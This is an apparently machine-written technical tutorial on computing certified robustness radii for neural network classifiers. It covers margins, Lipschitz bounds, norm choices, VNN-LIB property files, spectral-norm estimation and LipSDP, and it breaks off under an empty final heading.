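# Computing and validating certified safety budgets for trained neural networks

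## What a certified safety budget is

A certified safety budget is a proved lower bound on the size of the smallest disturbance that can make a neural network's output violate a checked property. The disturbance may be a change to the input (such as noise in a camera image), a change to the network's stored weights, or rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The property is usually that the network keeps giving the same answer. If the budget at a photograph of a stop sign is 0.5, then no change to the photograph smaller than 0.5, measured in an agreed way, can alter the answer, even if nobody has tried that change. "Safety budget" is a working term for what researchers usually call a "certified radius" or "robustness radius". Most of their work concerns classifiers.

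### Scores and margins

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input it computes one number per class, called a score or logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. A margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a competing class. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins at every input, and the smallest is the margin over the runner-up. A margin of zero means a tie, and Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, describe the choice among tied classes as arbitrary.

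Papers define the margin slightly differently. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) subtracts from the score of the true class, so its margin is negative when the network is wrong. Subtracting from the score of the chosen class instead lets an operator compute the margin on a deployed network, where no true label is available.

### Why passing tests is not enough

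Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Changes found by optimisation, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, made it misclassify every image, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. In another demonstration, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them.

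A tester who had tried only random noise would have found nothing wrong with that small network. Its inputs have 784 pixels, so an image can change in an enormous number of directions, and Szegedy and colleagues describe the harmful ones as leading into low-probability pockets that random sampling rarely hits. A test shows only how the network behaves on the inputs tested. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with defences, which researchers have repeatedly shown to withstand the known attacks before a better search broke them.

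The problem seen in the small networks of 2013 persists today. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that basic techniques about a decade old can mislead current commercial models that answer questions about pictures.

### Robustness within a radius

A classifier is robust at an input x within radius r if it gives the same answer at every input x′ no further than r from x:

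‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r  implies  class(x′) = class(x)

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. For now, we can take it to be the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A certificate is a statement that this condition holds for a particular x and r, and a certifier is any program that issues certificates.

No useful classifier is robust at every input, because some inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes. Certificates therefore apply to individual inputs. Each certificate is a claim about every point in a ball around its input. The ball contains far too many points to run through the network one by one, so the certifier needs an argument that covers them all at once.

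### The Lipschitz constant and the certification rule

The simplest such argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. In the standard definition, given by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a function f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3.

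The margin against a given competitor is itself a function of the input, so it too has a Lipschitz constant. Moving the input by at most r can lower the margin by at most L · r. The chosen class therefore stays ahead if

margin > L · r  for every competing class.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states the rule in this form, with a separate L for each pair of classes. Dividing by L gives the budget, which is the smallest value of margin/L over all competitors. A class other than the runner-up can determine the budget. For example, a runner-up with margin 1 and L = 2 allows a radius of 0.5, while a third class with margin 1.5 and L = 5 allows only 0.3. The inequality is strict because the scores may tie at equality, so a certifier can certify any radius below the budget but not the budget itself.

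The rule also works if L is only an upper bound on the true constant. Too large an L makes the budget smaller than necessary but still valid, while an L below the true constant may make it false. Szegedy and colleagues, who published early bounds of this kind, noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. It is hard to find an L for a whole trained network that is both valid and small enough to be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence: A Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes constants that hold over the whole input space as easy to state but often much too loose.

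Without L, the margin is close to meaningless as a measure of safety. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer image classifier around one small photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself, which seems large, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A second network, built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

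### A network small enough to check by hand

A simple example network has two inputs and two classes. Its first layer multiplies the input by the matrix W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). ReLU then replaces any negative numbers with zero. The output layer is the identity, so the two ReLU outputs are the class scores.

At the input (1, 0.5), the first layer gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The network chooses the first class with a margin of 1.

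The Lipschitz bound for this margin is a product of three factors:

- W1 stretches every vector by exactly √2. This is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.
- ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so its factor is 1.
- Subtracting the second score from the first multiplies a change by at most √2, the length of the vector (1, −1).

The product is √2 × 1 × √2 = 2, and the budget is 1/2 = 0.5. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives the margin bound this way for any network made of ReLU and dense layers without added constants. Brau and colleagues arrange the same calculation differently, taking L for the whole vector of scores (√2 here) and dividing the margin by L · √2, which again gives 0.5.

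The network is simple enough that we can compare the budget with the true distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes or ties. Near (1, 0.5) the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so the two classes tie where x₂ = 0. The nearest such point is (1, 0), exactly 0.5 away, where both scores equal 1. Slightly further on, at (1, −0.1), the scores are 0.9 and 1.1, so the answer has changed. The budget at (1, 0.5) equals the true distance of 0.5.

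That input is a lucky choice. At (0, 1) the first layer gives 1 and −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The margin is again 1, so the rule again gives 0.5. But the nearest tie is now at (−0.5, 0.5), where both scores are zero, and it lies about 0.71 away. The second unit is switched off throughout this neighbourhood, so the margin there changes at a rate of at most √2, while the bound of 2 has to hold over the entire plane. The budget is still valid, but it is about 30% smaller than it could be.

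### One margin for three kinds of disturbance

Rounding and changes to the weights also shift the scores, and they reduce the same margin as changes to the input. Yayla and Kumar study networks whose weights are stored in unreliable memory, where single bits can flip, and use the margin to measure how much bit flipping a network tolerates. They note that faulty computations and sensor noise also affect the margin.

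Murray turns the idea into a certification rule for rounding. The margin must remain positive after subtracting L · r for the movement of the input and a further amount for the rounding error at the original input and at every other input within the radius. Evans and Tanner prove a similar rule for weights. Any change to the weights that alters a correct answer must have a Euclidean norm of at least the margin divided by the product of √2 and the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights.

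Protecting against all three disturbances at once requires dividing one margin among them. If an engineer sets aside 0.1 of the example network's margin at (1, 0.5) for rounding and 0.3 for changes to the weights, 0.6 remains for movement of the input, and dividing by 2 gives a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Three certificates, each computed from the full margin of 1, would each hold if only its own disturbance occurred, but could fail if the disturbances occurred together. The amounts set aside must also be large enough for every input within the radius, because changing the weights can change the network's sensitivity as well as its scores.

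### Sound and complete certifiers

A certificate is false if some input within the stated radius violates the property, and a certifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that refuses every request is sound. Murray calls such a certifier vacuous. Useful certifiers that work by approximation stay sound by erring in only one direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* allows the approximation to include internal states that no real input produces, but requires it to include every state that a real input does produce.

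A certifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves that the property holds or finds a counterexample. The Lipschitz rule is sound but incomplete. For the example network at (0, 1) with radius 0.6, the check fails because 2 × 0.6 exceeds the margin of 1, yet the network is robust there, since the nearest tie is 0.71 away. A failed check therefore means "unknown", not "unsafe". Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

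The field's annual competition treats a false answer as much worse than no answer. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points. Running out of time or answering "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn.

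Bugs in a certifier can produce false certificates even when its underlying mathematics is right. Tobler and colleagues found a bug in a published certifier that made it compute far too small a Lipschitz constant for networks with very small weights. They took an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness and rescaled two of its layers in a way that barely affects its true Lipschitz constant. The certifier then reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, at a radius of 1.58. The researchers produced adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images certified as robust. This was a deliberate attack, so it does not show how often honest users meet such errors.

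### Stability and correctness

A certificate of robustness means that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right. If the input (1, 0.5) really belongs to the second class, the margin is still 1 and the budget is still 0.5, but the certificate now guarantees that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. A network that gives the same answer to every input has an unlimited budget, however often it is wrong. As Brau and colleagues observe, certifying correctness would require access to the true answer at the moment of use, and no existing method comes close to that.

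Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at a given radius. If a network gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, and the certifier certifies 70 of those 90 and 5 of the other 10, the certified robust accuracy is 70%. The figure depends on the certifier as well as the network, because a network can be hard to fool even when no available tool can prove it. Conversely, a short formula gives the exact distance to a linear classifier's boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

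### The stages of the work

Getting from a trained network to a budget that someone can act on takes five stages:

1. Choose the property, the inputs for which it should hold, and the size of disturbance that matters.
2. Compute the bound, if necessary after training the network in a way that makes a useful bound possible.
3. Extend the bound to the program that will actually run, with its rounding and with any export, compression or later update of the weights.
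4. Check the certifier itself, by proof and by testing.
5. Decide what the resulting number permits, for example whether to approve the system or to restrict its use.

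## Choosing the property, the inputs and the size of the disturbance

Before anyone computes a bound, an engineer has to decide which property the output must satisfy, for which inputs, how to measure a disturbance, and how large a disturbance to allow. A certifier takes these decisions as given, so if they are poor, the certificate can be true and still be irrelevant to the danger the engineer was worried about.

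### The property and the inputs

Most published certificates guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same within a ball around one test image. A network that controls a machine often has only a few inputs, each a physical quantity with known limits, so an engineer can require a property to hold over a whole range of conditions.

Take a network that advises a pilot. Its inputs are the distance to another aircraft, the bearing of that aircraft and the closing speed. It scores three actions: do nothing, turn left, turn right. With thresholds chosen only for illustration, a collision-avoidance rule might read: if the other aircraft is 500 to 3,000 metres away, within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of straight ahead, and closing at 100 to 300 metres per second, the network never advises doing nothing. In logical form:

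for all d in [500, 3000], b in [−0.2, 0.2], c in [100, 300]:  max(left, right) > nothing

This region is a box that contains infinitely many encounters and is not centred on a sample. The margin is now the larger turning score minus the score for doing nothing. Its smallest value over the box is the amount left for rounding and changes to the weights.

The rule is also incomplete. A network that always turned towards the other aircraft would satisfy it, so the engineer needs further rules about the direction of the turn.

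### What a radius means in an image

Researchers often use the l∞ norm as well as the Euclidean (l2) norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an l∞ radius lets every value change by up to the radius at once.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) allows one value to move by 36 levels if the others stay fixed. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by 36/√150,528, or about 0.09 of a level.

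| Image | Values | l2 radius | If one value moves | If all move equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 levels | 2.7 levels each |
| Small colour photograph, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 36/255 | 36 levels | 0.65 of a level each |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 36/255 | 36 levels | 0.09 of a level each |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1 | 255 levels | 0.66 of a level each |

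These disturbances are small compared with ordinary camera noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of one level moves the larger photograph by about 388 levels in the l2 norm, or 1.5 on the rescaled range, which is outside both radii in the table. The certificate therefore doesn't cover such noise, though random noise usually doesn't change the network's answer. Even rounding the image to whole levels typically moves it by about 0.44, three times 36/255.

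In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) describe 36/255 as the customary radius for Lipschitz methods and 1 as the customary radius for randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. They trained separate networks for the two radii on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their best certified robust accuracy was 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1. The network trained for the larger radius was also less accurate on undisturbed images, at 41.0% against 57.0%. The engineer therefore has to choose the radius before training, weighing protection against larger disturbances against the loss of accuracy.

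*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) derives the figure of 36/255 from an l∞ radius of 2/255 on small colour photographs, by choosing an l2 ball of roughly the same volume. The figure is not based on any camera or attacker. The conversion multiplies the l∞ radius by √(d/π), where d is the number of input values. It gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. If d includes all three colour values per pixel, the result is about 62.5/255. The same conversion turned an l∞ radius of 0.1 on handwritten digits into 1.58, the radius at which Tobler and colleagues later produced their false certificates.

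It is better to start from the application, using the sensor's error or the largest change an attacker could make unnoticed. The spacing of the data also limits how large the radius can be. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if two inputs with different correct answers lie less than twice the radius apart, the balls around them overlap, so accuracy and robustness must conflict. The digits avoid this conflict at a radius of 1.58, since any two images in that collection are at least 3.24 apart. A radius alone is hard to interpret for an unfamiliar dataset. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) remark in *Position* that a ball of radius 2 might contain every sample in the collection or only the one at its centre.

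### Converting between norms

For a change v to an input with d values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞

For inputs with d dimensions, an l2 certificate of radius r guarantees an l∞ radius of r/√d, because a cube of that half-width just fits inside the l2 ball. An l∞ certificate of radius s also guarantees an l2 radius of s, since the l2 ball of that radius fits inside the cube. Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that a certificate of radius r in the lp norm guarantees a radius of min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r in the lq norm.

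Each conversion discards part of the region the certifier has proved safe. On the example network at (1, 0.5), the l2 budget of 0.5 converts to an l∞ budget of 0.5/√2, about 0.35. The true l∞ distance to a tie is 0.5, because the second input has to fall from 0.5 to zero.

The loss is much worse with more inputs. To compare his l2 certifier with an l∞ tool, Murray converted an l2 radius of 0.3 on the digits to an l∞ radius of 0.0107, and one of 0.141 on small colour photographs to 0.00254. The second l∞ radius is less than one grey level, so a cube of that size around a stored photograph contains no other photograph with whole-number colour values, whereas the original l2 ball contains a great many. Murray therefore calls the converted certificate a weaker guarantee, and certified rates at "equivalent" radii in different norms do not measure the same thing.

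If an l2 ball and an l∞ ball are matched by volume, as in the derivation of 36/255, a certificate for either one does not carry over to the other. On the digits, an l2 radius of 1.58 was derived from an l∞ radius of 0.1, but certifying it guarantees robustness only up to an l∞ radius of 0.056.

### Writing the property for a machine

Most verification tools read the network from an ONNX file, a common exchange format for trained networks, and the property from a separate file in a language called VNN-LIB. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the property file describes a counterexample. The engineer writes down the negation of what should hold, and the tool proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the description. After a line giving the version, the collision-avoidance rule looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

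```
(declare-network advisor
  (declare-input X float32 [3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 500.0) (<= X[0] 3000.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.2) (<= X[1] 0.2)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 100.0) (<= X[2] 300.0)))
(assert (and (>= Y[0] Y[1]) (>= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

Y[0] is the score for doing nothing, and the last line describes the failure, in which doing nothing scores at least as high as both turns. If the last "and" were "or", a proof would require both turns to outscore doing nothing, which a sensible network would often fail. For ordinary robustness "or" is correct, because the network fails if any one competing output scores at least as high as the correct one. If a mistyped bound leaves the box empty, no input can satisfy the description, so the tool reports a proof that covers no input. The bounds must also be in the units that the network receives. If earlier software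 divides distances by 1,000, the first range should be 0.5 to 3.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four faults in version 1.0 of the language:

- It had no formal grammar, so tools implemented incompatible variants.
- It allowed one network with one input array and one output array. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into a single file, which was then not the file they deployed.
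- It had no types, so a query could not state whether the tool should reason about exact real numbers or about the rounded numbers of a computer.
- It had no formal semantics (a definition of the exact mathematical question that a query poses), so nobody could prove that a tool answered that question.

Version 2.0 supplies a grammar, a type system and a semantics, which Roy and colleagues formalised in the proof assistant Agda. A query can declare several networks, or the same network twice. An engineer needs two copies to state, for example, that raising an applicant's income while changing nothing else never lowers a credit score. A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, to compare a network with its compressed version. It can constrain values inside a network as well as its outputs.

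A user who writes "real" instead of "float32" in a query allows the tool to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed program.

Ladner and colleagues also say that version 2.0 added nonlinear operations. These matter for the choice of norm because a box needs only upper and lower bounds, while an l2 ball needs a sum of squares. Roy and colleagues are less clear. They say the arithmetic operations are the same as in version 1.0, but elsewhere they list nonlinear arithmetic as a new feature. Version 1.0 had no grammar, so it probably never defined which operations were allowed.

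Adoption has been quick, and every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification. Tools fell back on version 1.0 when a specification contained constructs they did not recognise. ONNX has no formal semantics, so version 2.0 defines the meaning of a query relative to whatever semantics is supplied for the network file. A working group has been preparing a semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

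### From a test set to deployment

Suppose a certifier certifies 9,574 of 10,000 test images. The certified rate is 95.74%, but another 10,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.9574 × 0.0426 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval is about plus or minus 0.4 points. Mangal and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality to relate the measured rate to the true one. It needs no assumption about the shape of the sampling error, and here it gives a wider interval of about plus or minus 1.4 points. A larger test set narrows the interval. Murray certified a physics dataset with 500,000 test inputs, where a rate near 82.5% has a usual interval of about plus or minus 0.1 points.

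The uncertainty is in the rate, since each certificate is a proof if the certifier is sound. Both intervals assume that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive carry much less information than ten thousand separate scenes, and a rate measured in daylight is not an estimate of the rate at night. The average rate can also be high even when the certifier certifies almost nothing in a rare class.

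Certified robust accuracy is useful within those limits. Mangal and colleagues prove that its true value is a lower bound on average accuracy against any attacker confined to the radius, provided that the correct answer never changes within the radius.

An operator who needs a guarantee for each input, rather than an average, can certify inputs as they arrive and reject any that fail or refer them to a person. If an attacker has moved an input by no more than the certified radius, the network gives the same answer as it would have given for the original. But an attacker who moves the input further can place it so far inside the wrong class that it is certified too. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn that a certified input may still have been altered.

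### Harms that do not fit in a ball

Many harmless changes are very large in every norm. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel inverts every pixel, but a person would still see the same stripes. On a 224 by 224 colour image, this shift has an l2 size of 388, more than 2,700 times 36/255.

Mangal and colleagues defend research on norm balls but concede that the balls are both too weak and too strong as a model of attackers. Real attackers need not stay inside a ball, and they rarely control every input value. An engineer can solve part of this problem by describing a change such as a rotation by its angle and requiring the property to hold over a range of angles, so that the ball surrounds the angle instead of the image. No such formula defines which images look the same to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker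 might fool both networks at once.

The objection is stronger when the claim is more ambitious. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees for whole AI systems, built from a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs work on fully specified rules, and that we have no complete set of such rules for physics, chemistry or biology. One of his examples is a proof that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, which would require defining harm and then predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. Such a prediction is far beyond current biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a specification and a world model only move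 the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

Steve Omohundro, who had proposed such proofs with Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion beneath Dickson's essay. He complains in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro, 2024) that the approach is widely misunderstood. For DNA, he proposed proving only that the machine refuses any sequence without a valid digital signature from an authority that has reviewed it, so the machine need not recognise harmful sequences itself. This is a property of hardware and software that an engineer can write down. Proving it does not establish the larger claim, because the authority's judgement about harm lies outside the proof, and somebody still has to check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

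Most of the case for certification still holds for narrow components. The collision-avoidance rule concerns three measurable quantities and three actions, and breaking it is close to the harm itself. But the proof covers only what the network does with the numbers it receives. If a faulty sensor reports 4,000 metres when the true distance is 1,000, the network's input falls outside the box and the proof doesn't apply.

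For image classifiers, robustness within a ball is better understood as a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer after an invisible disturbance has a defect, but one that meets the requirement may still misclassify a rotated sign. The objection holds for general systems, such as models that write text or act on a computer, because nobody has a formula for the set of harmful outputs and the properties that researchers can certify for text cover only limited changes to the input. For these systems, engineers can specify mostly the controls around the model, such as a signature check or a fixed list of permitted actions.

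## Bounding the sensitivity of a whole trained network

Once the property and radius are fixed, a Lipschitz certifier needs one number L for each pair of classes. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so practical methods compute an upper bound. The method that takes the least computation uses only the weight matrices. An engineer runs it once on the finished network and reuses the result for every input and radius.

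### One factor for each layer

A dense layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector called the bias, and usually applies ReLU. Before ReLU, the outputs for two inputs u and v differ by W(u − v), because the bias cancels. This difference has length at most ‖W‖₂ · ‖u − v‖, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of W, and ReLU cannot make it longer. As in the example network, the layers' factors multiply, so the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms is a valid Lipschitz constant for everything before the output layer.

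Tobler and colleagues treat the output layer separately for each pair of classes. Each row of its matrix produces one score, so the margin between classes i and j depends only on the difference between two rows. For a network with n matrices, the bound is

L(i, j) = ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖Wₙ₋₁‖₂ × ‖rowᵢ − rowⱼ‖

The last factor is the length of the difference between two rows of the output matrix. Computing it separately for each pair of classes gives a bound smaller than or equal to the one obtained by using √2 times the spectral norm of the whole output matrix. For the output matrix [[3, 0], [0, 1]], the row difference is (3, −1), with length 3.16, while √2 times the spectral norm is 3√2, or 4.24. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, so nearly all the computing time goes into the spectral norms of the hidden layers.

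### Power iteration

Programs usually approximate the spectral norm of a large matrix W by power iteration. This method starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by its transpose Wᵀ, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is the stretch along the current direction, ‖Wv‖/‖v‖.

The matrix [[3, 0], [0, 1]] has a spectral norm of 3. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 2.24, then 2.98, then 2.9998. Each estimate is the stretch of one particular vector, and the spectral norm is the largest stretch of any vector, so the estimates approach 3 from below. Underestimates are unsafe for certification, because too small an L makes the budget too large. The method can also get stuck. Starting from (0, 1), it always returns 1, because multiplying by WᵀW leaves that vector unchanged. A random start makes this unlikely, but even when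 the estimates level off, that doesn't prove they have reached the norm.

On ordinary networks the error is usually small. The unverified certifier in which Tobler and colleagues found bugs uses power iteration. On their digit classifier, it certified 95.76% of the test images, compared with 95.74% with sound norms. On their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 46.42% and 46.12% respectively. Tobler and colleagues consider power iteration good enough for training, which needs only an estimate, and recommend sound norms for certifying the finished network.

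### Gram iteration

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so it is a safe upper bound. It is also quick to compute, but it combines the stretch in every direction, while the spectral norm measures only the largest. A 128 by 128 matrix that only rotates its input has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of √128, about 11.3. In Murray's networks, simple formulas of this kind overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, the overestimate reaches a factor between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, which is too large for a useful certificate.

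Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm and tightens it:

1. Replace the matrix A with AᵀA, which squares its spectral norm.
2. Repeat this n times.
3. Take the Frobenius norm of the final matrix.
4. Take the square root n times to undo the squaring.

The result is an upper bound because the Frobenius norm in step 3 is an upper bound and square roots preserve the order of positive numbers. It is tight because the square roots also shrink the factor by which the Frobenius norm overestimates. For W1 in the example network, the first step gives [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which has Frobenius norm √8, and one square root reduces this to 1.68.

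| Iterations | Bound on ‖W1‖₂ | L for the margin | Budget at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.48 |
| exact norm | 1.414 | 2 | 0.5 |

Every row gives a valid budget, so stopping early only makes the budget smaller. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with 512 rows can exceed its spectral norm by a factor of up to √512 ≈ 22.6. After twelve iterations in exact arithmetic, the excess is below 0.08%.

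Repeated squaring soon produces very large or very small entries. Both Tobler and colleagues and Murray therefore divide each new matrix by c, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, and round the entries. They also record an upper bound δ on the error introduced at that step. The program then works back through the steps, replacing its current bound s with √(c · (s + δ)) at each one. Adding δ ensures that the result is still an upper bound despite the error. In the first iteration on W1, c is about 2.83 and the rescaled matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1, so s is 1 and the bound is √c, or 1.6818. If rounding could have changed the matrix by up to 0.001, the bound would be 1.6826.

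Tobler and colleagues do these calculations in exact fractions, which they cut to 16 decimal places after each iteration. The calculations took 17 minutes for their digit classifier, which has eight hidden layers of 128 units. They took 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only 1,536 hidden units but 3,072 inputs.

Murray moves the matrix product AᵀA, the step that takes the most computation, into float64, the 64-bit number format that processors handle directly. Each entry of the product is a sum of p terms, where p is the number of rows of A. The relative rounding error in each sum is at most about p · u, where the unit roundoff u is 2⁻⁵³. The Frobenius norm of the whole matrix's error is at most about p · u · ‖A‖F², plus a tiny allowance for numbers too small for the format's full precision. Murray's program adds this amount to δ, does the remaining calculations in exact fractions,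 and does not issue a certificate if any entry overflows.

The program also saves time by using the smaller of AᵀA and AAᵀ, which have the same spectral norm. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier is a 512 by 3,072 matrix, so the program uses a 512 by 512 product instead of a 3,072 by 3,072 one, and each later squaring needs 216 times fewer multiplications. With both changes, computing all the norms takes 19.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions. Each layer's bound agrees with the exact version to within 3.5 parts in 10¹¹. For networks with five hidden layers, the time rose from 2.8 seconds at 128 units per layer to 192 seconds at 1,024.

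### Why exact norms still give a loose product

The product covers the worst case, in which the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose a first layer [[3, 0], [0, 1]] feeds, through ReLU, a second layer [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. Both norms are 3, so the product is 9. But the first layer triples only the first coordinate and the second triples only the second, so no change grows by more than a factor of 3. With ten such pairs in sequence, the product exceeds the true constant by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

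The bound is also loose because it doesn't account for units that ReLU has switched off, as at (0, 1). At the input (0.2, 1), the example network's first layer gives 1.2 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0. The margin is 1.2 and L is 2, so the certified budget is 0.6, but the nearest tie, at (−0.4, 0.4), is about 0.85 away.

A better global bound cannot recover this loss. Where both units are on, the margin is 2x₂, which changes at a rate of 2, so 2 is the exact Lipschitz constant for the whole plane. Any improvement has to use the fact that the second unit is off around this input.

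The size of these losses depends heavily on the network and the task. For the digit classifier of Tobler and colleagues, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of test images are robust, only 1.72 percentage points above the certified share. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, 46.1% of test images were certified and Murray's attacks proved 33.4% not robust, which leaves 20.5% undecided. Murray takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose there, although stronger attacks might also show that some of the undecided images are not robust. The developers had trained both networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, and ordinary networks usually do much worse.

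### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called LipSDP that analyses the layers together. It starts from a simple fact about ReLU. If a unit's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which there are non-negative weights λ, one per unit, such that

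L² · ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ λ₁b₁(a₁ − b₁) + λ₂b₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here Δx is the change in the network's input and Δy is the change in its output. The inequality must hold for every Δx and every choice of the b values. For actual ReLU units the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side cannot be negative, and the output moves at most L times as far as the input. All the terms are quadratic, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Minimising L under this condition is a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

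For the pair of layers above, LipSDP lowers the bound from 9, given by the product, to 3. With L = 3 and weights of 2 and 18, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side is (3Δx₁ − b₁)² + 9(Δx₂ − b₂)². This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and the bound is valid. On the example network, LipSDP does not improve on the product, which already equals the true global constant of 2.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight per unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, which makes the problem smaller but gives a bound of 5 instead of 3 on the pair of layers. LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate, adds constraints linking pairs of units. These constraints are wrong because they imply that if the inputs of two ReLU units rise by the same amount, their outputs also rise by equal amounts. But if one unit's input rises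 from −1 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1, only the second output changes. ul Abdeen and colleagues avoid the published counterexamples by keeping one weight per unit. The same problem affects *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which splits the large matrix condition into smaller ones. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), that method is valid only when the links between units are switched off.

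The evidence that LipSDP is nearly exact is also weaker than it looks. Fazlyab and colleagues compared their bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on the true constant, but in ReLU networks this norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x and has a constant of 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. LipSDP-Neuron cannot return less than 2 for this network because its constraints allow both units to be on at once. A LipSDP bound close to the norm is therefore close to the lowest value the method can return, which may still be some way above the true constant.

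### Scaling semidefinite methods

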